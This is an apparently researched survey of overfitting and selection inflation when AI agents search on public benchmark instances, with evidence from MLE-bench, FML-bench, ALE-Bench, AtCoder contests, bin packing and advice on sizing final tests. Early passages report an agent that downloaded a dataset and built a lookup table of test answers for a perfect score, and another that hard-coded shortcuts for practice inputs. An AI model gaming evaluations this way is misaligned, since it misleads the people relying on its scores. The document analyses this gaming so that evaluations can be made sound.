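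The small number of candidates probably helped keep overfitting low. According to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, an agent that runs one experiment at a time may finish only about 1 to 20 candidates a day when models take a long time to train. At that rate, eight workers would finish at most 480 in three days. The researchers warn that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

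Hiding the test labels doesn't help if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks from AIRS-Bench, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems in five of the 11. For a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78. As with a scorer defect, such an entry may not show up in the gap.

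A milder version of the problem affects MLE-bench itself. Many winning Kaggle solutions are public, and the language models may have seen them in training. The researchers point out that a longer search could simply give a model more chances to recall one.

### Gaps in newer experiments

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between validation and test results directly. The researchers gave six agents the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same tools for editing and running code. Each agent had 100 attempts to improve an existing method on each of 18 research tasks, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times. The agents saw only validation scores. At the end, a program took the version with the best validation score and tested it once.

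The study measures every improvement as a fraction of the range between the worst and best possible scores. On a task scored by accuracy, an improvement of 0.03 would be three percentage points.

| Agent | Average improvement on the test | Average difference between validation and test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 |
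| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.040 |

The differences are between 13% and 30% of the improvements, so most of the agents' gains in validation were probably real. The figures can't show how much of the rest was overfitting because, like those of Bönisch and Losaria, they leave out the direction of each difference. Some tasks concern performance on new kinds of data, which may add a distribution shift.

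Autoresearch, the simplest of the six agents, keeps a change only if it improves the validation score. Its average difference was in the middle of the group, and its test results nearly matched those of the best agent, even though this method might seem especially prone to overfitting.

A better way to interpret a gap is to compare it with the gap of an entry that nobody tuned to the public instances. Without that comparison, one could easily blame the agents for the whole gap. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long engineering tasks, makes the comparison where a fixed reference design exists. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents' gap exceeded that of the best-known designs by 0.107 on the benchmark's reward scale (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set.

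The failed attempts in *OWE-Bench* nevertheless include clear cases of tuning to the practice instances. In a task on speeding up MicroPython, a small version of the Python programming language, an agent using OpenAI's Sol model built shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the core interpreter. In a page-layout task, an agent using Anthropic's Opus model relied on test results that were too noisy to tell its layouts apart. The benchmark's analysis covers the seven tasks on which development scores were least predictive of hidden scores. In five of them, the agent's main failure was not testing its work on cases like the hidden ones.

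Two of the leading MLE-bench systems also keep the scorer or the test labels away from the agent. Chen and colleagues' agent sends its predictions to a separate grading service that holds the validation labels. The Huawei team's agent never sees test scores, but the team checked them afterwards for one run, in which the agent had to tell icebergs from ships in satellite images. As the validation error fell from 0.110 to 0.060, the test score improved too. The team chose this single run as an example, so it shows only that a 24-hour search can make real progress.

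### Passing a strategy on in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested whether agents overfit so little because their successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. If so, a second agent should be able to match the first one's result from a very short message, without access to the validation data.

The researchers used eight datasets, including census tables, photographs, film reviews and text for training a language model. On each dataset, an agent called the *explorer*, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus model, tried up to several hundred versions of a training program. It saw each version's validation score but not the validation examples. The researchers saved a checkpoint whenever the score reached a new best, for a total of 41.

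For each checkpoint, another agent read the explorer's records and wrote a message of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent, the *reproducer*, received the message and the training data. It could not see the explorer's code or any validation score, and its instructions forbade it to search for better settings. A longer, 64-token message for classifying film reviews as positive or negative included the name of a public language model to train further and settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

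At 38 of the 41 checkpoints, the reproducer's model was at most 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms. The other three checkpoints were all on photographs. With the limit of 64 tokens, the count was also 38.

A 5% margin is generous for some datasets. On the census data, reproducers given no strategy averaged 79.2% accuracy, and explorers with one-bit feedback ended at 81.9%, only 3.4% better in relative terms. On the film reviews, the figures were 91.1% and 94.3%. On these two datasets, which supplied eight of the 41 checkpoints, a reproducer could pass without learning anything from the message.

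The test is more convincing where the explorer improved a lot. On artificial gene-expression data, reproducers without a strategy reached 62%, while explorers with one-bit feedback reached 75%. In a separate experiment, the researchers shortened the description of a language model that had about 30 unusual design choices. Reproducers given only 16 tokens did as well as the explorer, but those given eight did much worse, when the description no longer had room for the batch size and two details of the architecture.

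Bertran and colleagues also ran explorers that received only the one-bit feedback of their Ladder variant. On all eight datasets, with three runs on each, these explorers did as well on unseen data as those that received full scores, or slightly better. The researchers suggest that the agents mostly choose between very different strategies, whose effects are large enough to notice without exact scores.

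On the five classification datasets, the one-bit explorers' validation and holdout accuracies differed by 0.0 to 1.9 percentage points. For the final models, chance alone would typically produce a difference of half a point or less, so the largest difference, though small, may include some overfitting. By comparison, Roelofs and colleagues found that overfitting in human Kaggle contests usually affected accuracy by less than one point.

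### When agents can train on the validation data

The same kind of agent can overfit badly under other conditions. In a second series of experiments, Bertran and colleagues gave the explorers the labeled validation examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result was more than 10% better on the validation data than on unseen data. This difference is relative, so an accuracy of 90% is 11% better than one of 81%.

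The researchers also made overfitting easier by reducing the validation set for one collection of photographs from 5,000 images to 200, and by deliberately making 8% or 10% of the labels wrong on two datasets. On three datasets they changed only the instructions and the access to the data. The 38 checkpoints therefore show that agents can overfit heavily, but not how often they would in an ordinary contest.

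The agents' method was also cruder than tuning a model to its scores. In every case they trained on the validation data, either by mixing it with the training data or by training on it at the end. A person who did this would know that the validation score had become meaningless. An organiser should expect an agent to train on labelled public instances if it has them and is rewarded only for its score on them.

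The reproducers did not recover these gains from the short messages, even when Bertran and colleagues allowed 128 tokens. Their results followed the explorers' performance on unseen data rather than the explorers' inflated validation scores, so the method could also be used to audit for overfitting.

### Why a short description limits overfitting

In 2021, Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed estimating overfitting from the length of a model's description. They imagined explaining the model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. If a short explanation is enough for the referee to rebuild the model, the model can contain little information about the test set.

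The mathematics is the same as for lists fixed in advance. There are at most $V^{B+1}$ messages of up to $B$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, and each leads to one model if the training data and the reproducer's random choices are fixed. With probability $1-\delta$, the score of every such model on $n$ validation examples is therefore within

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln V+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value.

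For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 95% confidence, this limit is 19 percentage points with 5,000 validation examples and six points with 50,000 examples. The limit is loose because it treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely, although most are nonsense. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this and use the number of tokens only as a rough measure of complexity. The one-bit experiment gives a tighter guarantee because it allows far fewer sequences of responses.

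The guarantee for short messages also applies only to the reproducer's model. If the explorer's model has the same validation score, its strategy was probably simple too, but the explorer may have gained a little from tuning that the message left out. To get the formal guarantee, an organiser would have to enter the reproducer's model in the contest.

A more serious problem is that the reproducer is a language model trained on text about years of research on the same public datasets, unlike the referee Arora and Zhang had in mind. "Use this architecture with these settings" may be a short message only because other researchers already found on those datasets that the architecture and settings work well. Bertran and colleagues note that knowledge of the validation data gained in training would get around both of their limits. They give two reasons to doubt that this happened: the explorers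 improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and the reproducers did worse when messages became too short.

Their comparison with unseen data can't settle this for the standard benchmarks. For example, the validation and unseen sets for the photographs are random halves of the same published test set. If researchers had adapted their methods to that test set over the years, the methods would look equally good on both halves and the gap would be zero. Bertran and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with datasets collected after the language model's training ended.

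Short strategies can also fail for reasons the theory does not cover. The formula assumes that the validation examples come from the same source as the final ones. "Multiply all forecasts by 1.02" takes only a few tokens, but multipliers like this ruined many entries in the M5 competition when sales stopped following their usual pattern. A lucky random seed also takes only a few tokens, so a short description does not rule out selection inflation, which can be large in a contest with only 50 instances.

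## How AI systems use public instances in heuristic contests

An AI agent in a heuristic contest can test its programs on any number of new seeds, but the first published version of ALE-Agent, Sakana AI's agent for AtCoder's contests, searched on a fixed set of 50 inputs. A fixed set makes programs easier to compare and limits the computation needed to score them, but the search can overfit to it.

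### One search loop, step by step

Imajuku and colleagues describe how ALE-Agent works on a problem:

1. A language model reads the problem statement and writes the first programs.
2. The agent runs each program on the same 50 inputs and ranks it by its share of valid answers and its score.
3. The agent picks the most promising program that it has not yet expanded and asks the model for 30 revisions in parallel. The model sees the code, its score on each input, the best program so far and a hint, such as to look for a faster algorithm.
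4. The model gets three attempts at each revision, and the agent keeps the attempt with the best score.
5. The revisions join the pool, and the agent returns to step 3.

Scoring one program takes about ten seconds when 13 inputs run at a time. At that rate, scoring the agent's roughly 1,000 programs per problem would take 50,000 runs and almost three hours. Each round can produce 90 programs, so the search may have had only about 11 rounds, and therefore few chances to build on earlier scores.

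The scores were also more detailed than the totals from AtCoder's server. A list of 50 scores shows which inputs went badly. A revision aimed at those inputs may fix a general weakness or only improve results on a few maps.

### What a program can fit to fixed seeds

Many contest programs use *simulated annealing*, which starts from a rough answer and keeps making small random changes. It accepts some changes that make the answer worse, so that it doesn't get stuck, but accepts fewer of them as a parameter called the temperature falls. For the delivery problem ahc006, a change might swap one order for another or move a stop to a different place in the route.

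The starting temperature is an obvious thing to tune. Suppose that moving it by $x$ from its best overall value changes the score on seed $i$ by

$$a_i x-\frac{h}{2}x^2,$$

where $h$ measures how sharply the score falls away from the best value and the slopes $a_i$ average zero over all possible seeds. An entrant who tunes on $m$ seeds sees their average slope $\bar a$ and chooses $x=\bar a/h$. The public score then rises by $\bar a^2/(2h)$, and the expected score on new seeds falls by the same amount. Since the variance of $\bar a$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, so do both effects. If tuning the temperature separately for every seed would gain $r$ on average, tuning it once for all $m$ seeds inflates the public score by about

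$$\frac{r}{m}$$

and costs about as much on new seeds.

With $r=1\%$ and 50 seeds, tuning one parameter raises the public score by 0.02% and lowers the final score by the same amount. Tuning ten independent parameters of this kind would change each score by 0.2%, or by 2% with five seeds. The formula assumes that scores change smoothly near the best setting, but it explains why tuning a few parameters on 50 seeds usually does little harm unless the leading entries are very close.

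A program can also choose its search method based on the map, using one method if many restaurants lie near the office and another if they don't. Such a rule may reflect a real difference, but an agent that tries hundreds of rules will find some that fit 50 maps by luck, as in the mixing trick described earlier.

How a program divides its time is another choice of this kind. Given two seconds, it could use 0.3 seconds to choose orders and 1.7 seconds to improve the route, or the reverse. The best division depends on the maps and the computer, so an agent can fit the division to its own machine as well as to the seeds.

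In the extreme case, a program could recognise each of the 50 maps from its first few coordinates and print a stored route that the agent had found in hours of computing. A route for ahc006 has 100 stops, each chosen from 2,000 places, so it takes about 140 bytes to store. All 50 routes would fit into 7 kilobytes, and ALE-Bench, the benchmark on which Imajuku and colleagues tested ALE-Agent, allows programs of up to 512 kilobytes. The program would get an excellent public score, but the stored routes would be useless on any other map.

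A program can use precomputed data without overfitting. ALE-Agent's winning program for AHC058 used precomputed tables to run faster, according to Sakana AI. A table of intermediate results that apply to any input helps as much on the final set as on the public instances.

### Why solving new inputs limits overfitting

A program for ahc006 can check its own answers on a new map because it has the map and the scoring formula, whereas a classifier can't because the correct label is unknown. The program may try hundreds of thousands of changes and measure the exact length of each route. The agent's earlier search determined how the program looks for a route, but the program still finds the route on the new map. A slightly wrong temperature setting makes this search less efficient but not useless.

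This protection is weaker when a program has to act before it knows the whole input, as in some AtCoder problems that reveal information gradually or require the program to infer hidden quantities. The program's decisions then depend partly on what usually comes next, and an agent can learn the wrong expectations from 50 seeds.

Drawing fresh seeds helps in both cases. An agent could generate 50 new inputs for each round and score the parent again along with its revisions, which would take only about ten more seconds. All programs in the round would still run on the same inputs, but a program that was lucky in one round would be scored on different inputs in the next. The best of 90 revisions would still have an inflated score within its own round, but the search would stop accumulating advantages on the same 50 maps.

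### What ALE-Bench measures

Sakana AI and AtCoder released ALE-Bench in June 2025. The full version contains 40 past AtCoder problems, and the lite version contains ten of those. An AI system works on a problem in a timed session, during which it can test programs on 50 public inputs in the full version or five in the lite version. It can also generate as many new inputs as it likes and score programs on them. When it submits its chosen program, the benchmark runs a single *private evaluation* on the original contest's hidden inputs, and the session ends.

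For problems from short contests, this is stricter than what human entrants faced, because they saw their total scores on the hidden inputs after every submission. For problems from long contests, the lite version uses only the first 10% of the hidden inputs, which is still hundreds.

The five public inputs of the lite version are mainly useful for finding bugs. If scores have a standard deviation of 10% between inputs, an average over five has a standard error of 4.5%, compared with 1.4% for 50. Imajuku and colleagues ran ALE-Agent on the lite problems but let it score candidates on 50 inputs. They tested three versions, all with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a four-hour limit. The table gives each version's average *performance*, AtCoder's rating-like measure of a single result. People average about 1,260 on this measure.

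| Version of ALE-Agent | Short contests | Long contests | All | Cost per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One revision at a time | 1,121 | 1,213 | 1,167 | $8 |
| With expert hints and three attempts per revision | 1,448 | 1,079 | 1,264 | $11 |
| With 30 revisions in parallel as well | 2,285 | 1,474 | 1,879 | $100 |

The costs imply about 80 model responses per problem for the second version and about 890 for the third. The third version therefore had roughly ten times as many chances to overfit the same 50 inputs, yet it did much better on inputs it had never used. The table doesn't show how much the public scores rose, so they may have risen more than the scores on unused inputs. The averages are also rough because they cover only ten problems. But any harm from overfitting was much smaller than the benefit of the longer search.

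The agent's lower results in long contests are not evidence of overfitting either, because the private evaluation works the same way in short and long contests. Human entrants in long contests also had one or two weeks, while the agent had four hours. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent did best where simulated annealing suited the problem. The agent sometimes failed to fix bugs or kept refining code that contributed little to the score.

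Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025), updated in March 2026, ranks language models on programs they write without an agent's search. Each model produces 15 programs and is represented by the one with the median score on 50 local inputs. Using the median instead of the best avoids most selection inflation but hides what a model could achieve by keeping its best program. A table of 102 models on ALE-Bench, the benchmark by Imajuku and colleagues, shows only how often their programs were valid. Two versions of GPT-5.1 reached 100%, ahead of newer models such as GPT-5.5 at its highest setting (97.5%) and Claude Fable 5 (96%). Almost all leading models can now write a valid program, so validity is a poor guide to which of them writes the best one.

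### Results in live contests

With AtCoder's permission, ALE-Agent has also competed against people in real time. It placed 154th in AHC046 and 21st among more than 1,000 entrants in AHC047, in May 2025. It rose from 82nd place during that contest because of a wider range of moves in its simulated annealing. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises a program at most a dozen times in four hours.

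The agent first won a contest seven months later, in AHC058. In the problem, some machines produced apples and others built those machines. Over 500 turns, the program had to decide which machines to upgrade and in what order. ALE-Agent made its first submission after two hours and immediately took the lead. It then competed for first place with the human contestant yosupo, who finished second, about 0.08% behind.

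Since short contests normally have no system test, ALE-Agent's winning score probably came from the same hidden inputs on which it had already received scores. But it can't have tuned its program to those inputs very much, because the five-minute wait between submissions would have allowed about 24 more in the remaining two hours. It searched mostly on its own computers.

The winning program also contained ideas that should work on any input of this kind. It assigned a value, which Sakana AI calls "virtual power", to machines that were not yet running. Its simulated annealing could rebuild large parts of a plan at once. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests at AtCoder, thought these large changes helped it escape from plans that small changes could not improve. A test on new inputs might have reversed its tiny lead over yosupo, but the program would very likely still have scored well.

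Although ALE-Agent won AHC058, its overall results after that contest corresponded to 66th place among active users. OpenAI's systems did better, and against stronger fields, at the World Tour Finals. The 2026 final included a system test, so tuning to the provisional inputs could not have been enough to beat the human finalists.

### Training a model on a single problem

ALE-Agent leaves its language models unchanged and learns only by adding results to their instructions. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, instead trained the model during the search. Their method, TTT-Discover, takes 50 training steps on a single problem. In each step, an open model from OpenAI writes 512 programs, most of them based on earlier ones. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like the highest-scoring ones. A run produces 25,600 programs and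 costs about $500.

For AtCoder problems, the researchers generated local inputs with the public generator and used the scores on them as the reward. They then submitted the best program for each of two past contests to AtCoder's hidden tests. In ahc039, the program must draw a fishing net on a map to catch as many of one kind of fish as possible while avoiding another. The search for this problem started from an ALE-Agent program that would have placed fifth, while the search for ahc058 started from scratch.

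The model's weights could in principle have stored a lot of information about the local inputs. But AtCoder received only a C++ program with a two-second limit, so that information could affect the result only through the program.

| Entry | Score on ahc039 | Score on ahc058 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best human in the contest | 566,997 | 847,674,723 |
| ALE-Agent | 550,647 | 848,373,282 |
| ShinkaEvolve, another program-search system | 558,026 | – |
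| Best of 25,600 programs, without training or reuse | 554,171 | 772,429,752 |
| TTT-Discover | 567,062 | 848,414,228 |

On ahc058, TTT-Discover scored almost 10% more than the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model. Both methods chose from the same number of candidates, and the training did not use the hidden inputs. The improvement must therefore have come from responding to scores, and it carried over to new inputs.

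The comparison with people is much closer. On ahc039, TTT-Discover's lead over the best human was 65 points, or 0.01%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between inputs. The researchers also had more time than the human entrants because both contests were already over.

Other systems have since raised the score on ahc058. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) train only a small model that suggests changes, while a larger, fixed model writes the code. Their program scored 850,082,731 on AtCoder, only 0.28% more than the best human score in the contest. A system called SimpleTES scored 849,325,750.

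Research groups compare their systems by submitting programs to ahc058 after the contest, so its hidden inputs have in effect become a benchmark. A group that submits many programs and reports the best score is using these inputs as a public set, even though it never sees them.

### New seeds and new kinds of instance

AtCoder's hidden inputs come from the same generator as the practice inputs, so these results show that programs can transfer to new seeds. The results provide little evidence about inputs from a different generator. Research on *online bin packing* provides better evidence about that case. In this problem, items arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each into a bin before the next one appears, using as few bins as possible.

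Several of the rules that language models have produced for this problem come from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly asks a model to improve the best programs so far. Others come from a similar system, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH). The developers of both systems tested the rules mostly on new instances of the kind used in the search. On those instances, the rules beat the best-known ones designed by people.

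*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five of these evolved rules with five standard ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. For each rule, it measured how many more bins the rule used than a theoretical minimum and added up the averages for the 12 datasets. Best Fit, a human-designed rule that puts each item into the fullest bin with enough room, had the lowest total. The table shows its result and those of four evolved rules. Two of these were evolved on instances with uniformly distributed item sizes, and two on instances with sizes from a Weibull distribution, which resembles the distribution of sizes in many real scheduling problems.

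| Rule | Instances used in the search | Rank out of ten | Results by dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best Fit | None | 1 | Best or tied for best on ten of 12 |
| FS1 (FunSearch) | Uniform | 2 | Tied for best on one |
| EoC (code-only version of EoH) | Weibull | 4 | Best on the Weibull dataset, tied for best on another |
| FS2 (FunSearch) | Uniform | 8 | Best on one |
| FSW (FunSearch) | Weibull | 10 | Worst on all 12 |

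The code of FS1 suggests how a rule can depend on its training instances. FS1 gives a bin a high score if the item fits almost exactly. The score falls to 0.9 if eight or nine units of space would remain, then rises to 0.99 for large remainders, so the rule avoids leaving small spaces that few later items can fill. But these thresholds are fixed numbers of units, so they don't scale with bin capacity, which ranges from 50 to 1.5 million across the 12 datasets.

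When bins are very large, almost any remaining space is above the last threshold, so nearly all bins get the same score. If ties go to the earliest bin, FS1 then behaves like *First Fit*, a standard rule that uses the first bin with enough room. FS1 may have come second overall because it falls back on this sensible rule where its learned thresholds no longer apply.

In its original tests, FSW beat the standard rules on three Weibull datasets, each with only five instances. But on Sim and colleagues' Weibull dataset, which had different parameters, it was the worst of the ten rules. An evolved rule can therefore perform poorly even on new instances from the same family of distributions, although EoC did well on this dataset.

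Bin-packing rules are probably more fragile than most contest programs because they must choose a bin for each item without knowing which items will follow. They can't try out alternatives on the actual instance, as a program for ahc006 can. The ranking is also demanding because it includes many kinds of instance that the evolved rules weren't designed for. A contest entrant who knows the generator has no reason to prepare for all of them.

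### Evolving the instances along with the programs

If the final set may contain unfamiliar instances, the search can look for difficult ones itself. Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, treat this as a game between programs that solve instances and programs that generate them. In their method, ASRO, each round has four steps:

1. Score every solver on instances from every generator.
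2. Find the mix of generators that is hardest for the current solvers, and the mix of solvers that copes best with it.
3. Have a language model search for a new solver that does well against the mix of generators, and for a new generator that causes trouble for the mix of solvers.
4. Add both to the collection.

Ke and colleagues ran eight rounds, always including some training instances from the original generator so that the solvers didn't specialise in strange cases. They compared this with EoH, which uses the same search method but trained only on instances from the original generator. The table gives the *excess*, which is how much worse an answer is than a reference solution or bound. It covers bin packing, the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a set of cities) and vehicle routing with limited loads.

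| Test instances | Compared with the original generator | Excess with EoH | Excess with ASRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bin packing, Weibull item sizes | Same family | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Bin packing, Hard28 in random order | New kind | 8.40% | 8.06% |
| Bin packing, Hard28 from small to large | New kind and order | 40.02% | 12.45% |
| Salesman, 100 uniformly placed cities | New draws | 0.27% | 0.05% |
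| Salesman, more than 1,000 cities | New kind and size | 4.20% | 3.00% |
| Vehicle routing, family X | New kind | 25.71% | 13.65% |

ASRO's largest improvement was on Hard28, a set of difficult bin-packing instances, with the items sorted from small to large. EoH's rule, Best Fit and First Fit all needed about 40% more bins than the minimum on these sorted instances. One of ASRO's generators had learned to produce sequences that seem easy to pack at first but leave awkward spaces for later items. Exposure to such sequences would favor solvers that keep room for large items. ASRO helped very little when the same items came in random order.

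Rules evolved on fixed training instances don't always do worse than human-designed ones on a new kind of instance. Ke and colleagues' EoH rule did slightly better than Best Fit on the Weibull instances and on Hard28 in random order.

ASRO also improved results on new draws from the original generator. For the traveling salesman problem, the relative improvement was largest on these draws, at about 80%, compared with 29% for tours of more than 1,000 cities. Better protection against unfamiliar types of instances can't explain the improvement on these draws. Ke and colleagues suggest that a search on fixed instances soon stops revealing weaknesses to correct, while new generators keep exposing more. ASRO's advantage remained when both methods had the same running time.

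EoH did better when Ke and colleagues trained it on a fixed mixture of city layouts, including clusters, grids and rings, than when they used uniform layouts alone, but it did not do as well as ASRO. Such a mixture is much easier to set up than ASRO, so an entrant who suspects that the final set differs from the public one could start with it.

*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) also evolves instances, but keeps many specialised solvers instead of searching for one that does well everywhere. It divides instances into regions by features such as the distances between cities, and stores the best solver for each region. At the end, it selects a small set of solvers that complement each other. The reported result for three solvers is the best of their three answers on each instance. A contest program could do the same, since it can score its own answers, but it would have to run all three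 solvers within the time limit.

The system trained on traveling salesman instances with 50 cities. With OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, three solvers had an average excess of 6.01% on new instances of that size, compared with 6.37% for the best rival method. At 200 cities, the figures were 12.18% and 15.21%, so the advantage was larger on instances that differed in size from the training instances.

In tests by Gungordu and colleagues, using regions mattered more than evolving the instances. Keeping the training instances fixed raised the average excess only from 9.57% to 10.24%, while replacing the regions with an ordinary pool of 20 solvers raised it to 13.12%. ASRO's results are stronger evidence for evolving instances, perhaps because its comparison method had neither specialised solvers nor varied instances.

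### When the given inputs are the whole task

In some contests, entrants should fit the public instances. Hash Code, a team competition that Google used to run, gave teams a few large input files. Teams uploaded their answers for those files, not a program, and were ranked on the quality of the answers. They could submit an answer that took hours to compute, whereas storing such an answer in a program would defeat the purpose of an AtCoder contest.

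In *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) wrote a simple *greedy* program for each of the eight online qualification rounds of Hash Code from 2015 to 2022. A greedy program builds an answer step by step, always taking the option with the highest score. FunSearch then evolved the function that assigns these scores. The researchers treated each input file as a separate problem, with its own scoring function and sometimes its own greedy program. Each candidate could run for up to 30 minutes, while AtCoder allows only a few seconds.

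The evolved answers would have beaten the top human team in five of the eight rounds, but the evolution had no time limit, while the teams had four hours. After two hours of evolution, or about 10,500 programs on average, the answers would still have qualified for the final in six rounds. The language model may have seen Hash Code solutions in training, although it was given only the greedy program and earlier scoring functions, not the problem statement.

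Choosing the best of 10,500 programs does not inflate its score here, because the score is the exact quality of its answer on the only inputs that count, and there is no separate final set. The same is true of the mathematical problems to which Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied TTT-Discover, where a function that proves a new bound is valid regardless of how many others the search tried first.

A Hash Code score doesn't measure how well the same function would work on another input. In the 2015 round, for example, teams had to arrange servers in a data centre. A company filling one data centre would want the best answer for that building, but a company that builds new ones every year would need a test on layouts that the search had never used.

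## Choosing the instances for the final test

How many instances a final test needs depends on how small a difference between two entries it should detect. Let $d$ be that difference in average score, and let $s$ be the standard deviation, across instances, of the difference between the two entries' scores. Over $m$ instances, the average difference has a standard error of $s/\sqrt m$. For $d$ to be at least $z$ standard errors, the organiser needs

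$$m\ge\left(\frac{zs}{d}\right)^2.$$

If $s$ is 10%, $d$ is 0.5% and $z$ is 2, the test needs 1,600 instances. The better entry would then finish ahead about 98% of the time, but half the time its measured lead would be smaller than two standard errors, so a sceptic could still attribute it to luck. For an 80% chance of a lead above two standard errors, $z$ has to be 2.84, which doubles the test to about 3,200 instances.

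| Smallest difference to detect | Instances if $s$ is 10% | Instances if $s$ is 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 100 | 9 |
| 1% | 400 | 36 |
| 0.5% | 1,600 | 144 |
| 0.1% | 40,000 | 3,600 |

ALE-Agent won AHC058 by about 0.08%. Confirming a lead that small would take 62,500 instances if $s$ were 10%, and about 5,600 if $s$ were 3%.

An organiser can estimate $s$ before the contest by running two different, reasonably good programs on 200 practice seeds. If the differences are roughly normal, this gives $s$ to within about 5%. The test will be more precise than planned if the leading entries' methods are more alike than those of the two trial programs.

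In a contest with right or wrong answers, $s^2$ is approximately the share of instances on which exactly one of the two entries is right. If that share is 4%, detecting a difference of half a percentage point takes 6,400 instances. Roelofs and colleagues suggested a number of the same order of magnitude, 10,000 examples, but to guard against adaptive overfitting.

### What a large test costs

AtCoder runs thousands of inputs for its long contests, according to Imajuku and colleagues, so it can detect differences of around half a per cent even between quite dissimilar programs. With 1,000 entrants, 1,600 inputs and two seconds per run, a system test takes about 890 processor hours, or 14 hours on 64 cores. With a ten-second limit, the test would take five times as long.

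The organiser may also have to run the test twice. AtCoder reported that programs ran slightly slower in the system test of AHC003. In a later contest, "Efficient Signal Control", some programs took much longer than in the provisional test despite a new countermeasure. According to AtCoder's *Clarifications* page, the company could not tell how many results were affected, so it reran every submission. It also told entrants to expect longer waits for final results, because it would now record the state of its servers and rerun tests where necessary.

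A two-stage test would reduce the number of runs from 1.6 million to 280,000. The organiser could run all 1,000 entries on 200 instances, then run the best 50 on 1,600 new ones and rank those 50 by their second-stage results alone. An entry that belongs near the top is unlikely to miss the best 50, but the places just below the cut are less certain.

When people have to make or label the instances, an organiser may be able to get only a few hundred. ARC Prize, an annual competition for AI systems, uses handmade puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the system must apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team scored 24.03% on the 120 final puzzles and the runner-up 16.53%. If one team succeeded and the other failed on 15% of the puzzles,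 the standard error of the difference is 3.5 points, so even this 7.5-point lead is only about two standard errors.

The teams in fourth and fifth place were 0.14 points apart, a sixth of one puzzle. Their order didn't affect the prize money, because third, fourth and fifth place each earned $5,000. Organizers can give equal prizes to entries that the test can't separate, which is easier than adding more instances.

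Small tests also make it easier to report only favourable results. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems for these puzzles, found an average score of 65.6% among systems tested on fewer than 100 puzzles and 38.8% among those tested on at least 100. Noise alone would raise some scores and lower others, so the difference must come largely from which puzzles and systems researchers chose to test or report.

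### Four sources of final instances

A larger final set reduces random error, but the source of the instances determines what the score measures.

| Source | What the final score measures | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh seeds from the public generator | Performance on new instances of a known kind | Little evidence about any other kind |
| Random split of one dataset | Performance on more data collected in the same way | Related examples can end up in both sets |
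| Data from after the deadline | Performance in conditions that nobody knew in advance | One period may be unusual, and results come late |
| Deliberately different instances | How well a method carries over to something new | Entrants can't easily prepare, and difficulty may change too |

Fresh seeds are the best choice for most heuristic contests, because they require only computing time and cause no distribution shift. The organiser can also reduce chance differences in difficulty between the public and final sets. If the generator draws the number of cities from a wide range, for example, the organiser can use the same mix of sizes in both sets.

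When nobody can extend a dataset, a random split serves a similar purpose. Both parts contain the same kinds of labelling errors and come from the same places and years, so an entry can exploit these quirks without its final score dropping.

Data collected after the deadline protect against leaks better than any secret file, because even the organiser doesn't have the answers while the contest is running. Kaggle's Nasdaq contest used such data. But all the data from one period share the same conditions, as the M5 competition showed. Several shorter periods spread over a year would give a fairer ranking than a single long period, but entrants would have to wait longer for the results.

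### Keeping related examples together

If an organiser randomly splits a dataset with ten scans of each patient, most patients will appear in both the training set and the final test set. A model can then score well by recognising patients instead of the disease.

The test data should differ from the training data in whatever will be new when someone uses the model. If a hospital will use it on new patients, all scans of one patient should go into the same set. If new hospitals will use it, all scans from one hospital should go into the same set, since a model may learn the marks that a particular scanner leaves on its images. For forecasts, the test data should come from a later period than the training data.

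Buildings in one satellite image of disaster damage share the same event, light and style of construction, but the next disaster will happen somewhere else. In *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) conclude that performing well on unseen events and regions remains an open problem. They also cite earlier work that found it difficult to predict how computer vision methods would rank on new kinds of data. A contest that tests entries on familiar regions could therefore overstate the winner's accuracy and pick the wrong winner.

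A split by group leaves fewer independent instances than the number of rows suggests. Suppose the true difference between two entries varies from group to group with a standard deviation of $\tau$. With $G$ groups of equal size and $m$ rows in total, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{G}+\frac{s^2}{m},$$

where $s$ now measures only the variation within groups. In Kaggle's brain-recording contest, the test rows came from only seven people. If $\tau$ were five percentage points, the first term alone would give a standard error of 1.9 points, and a million more rows from the same seven people would not reduce it. The organiser would need more people.

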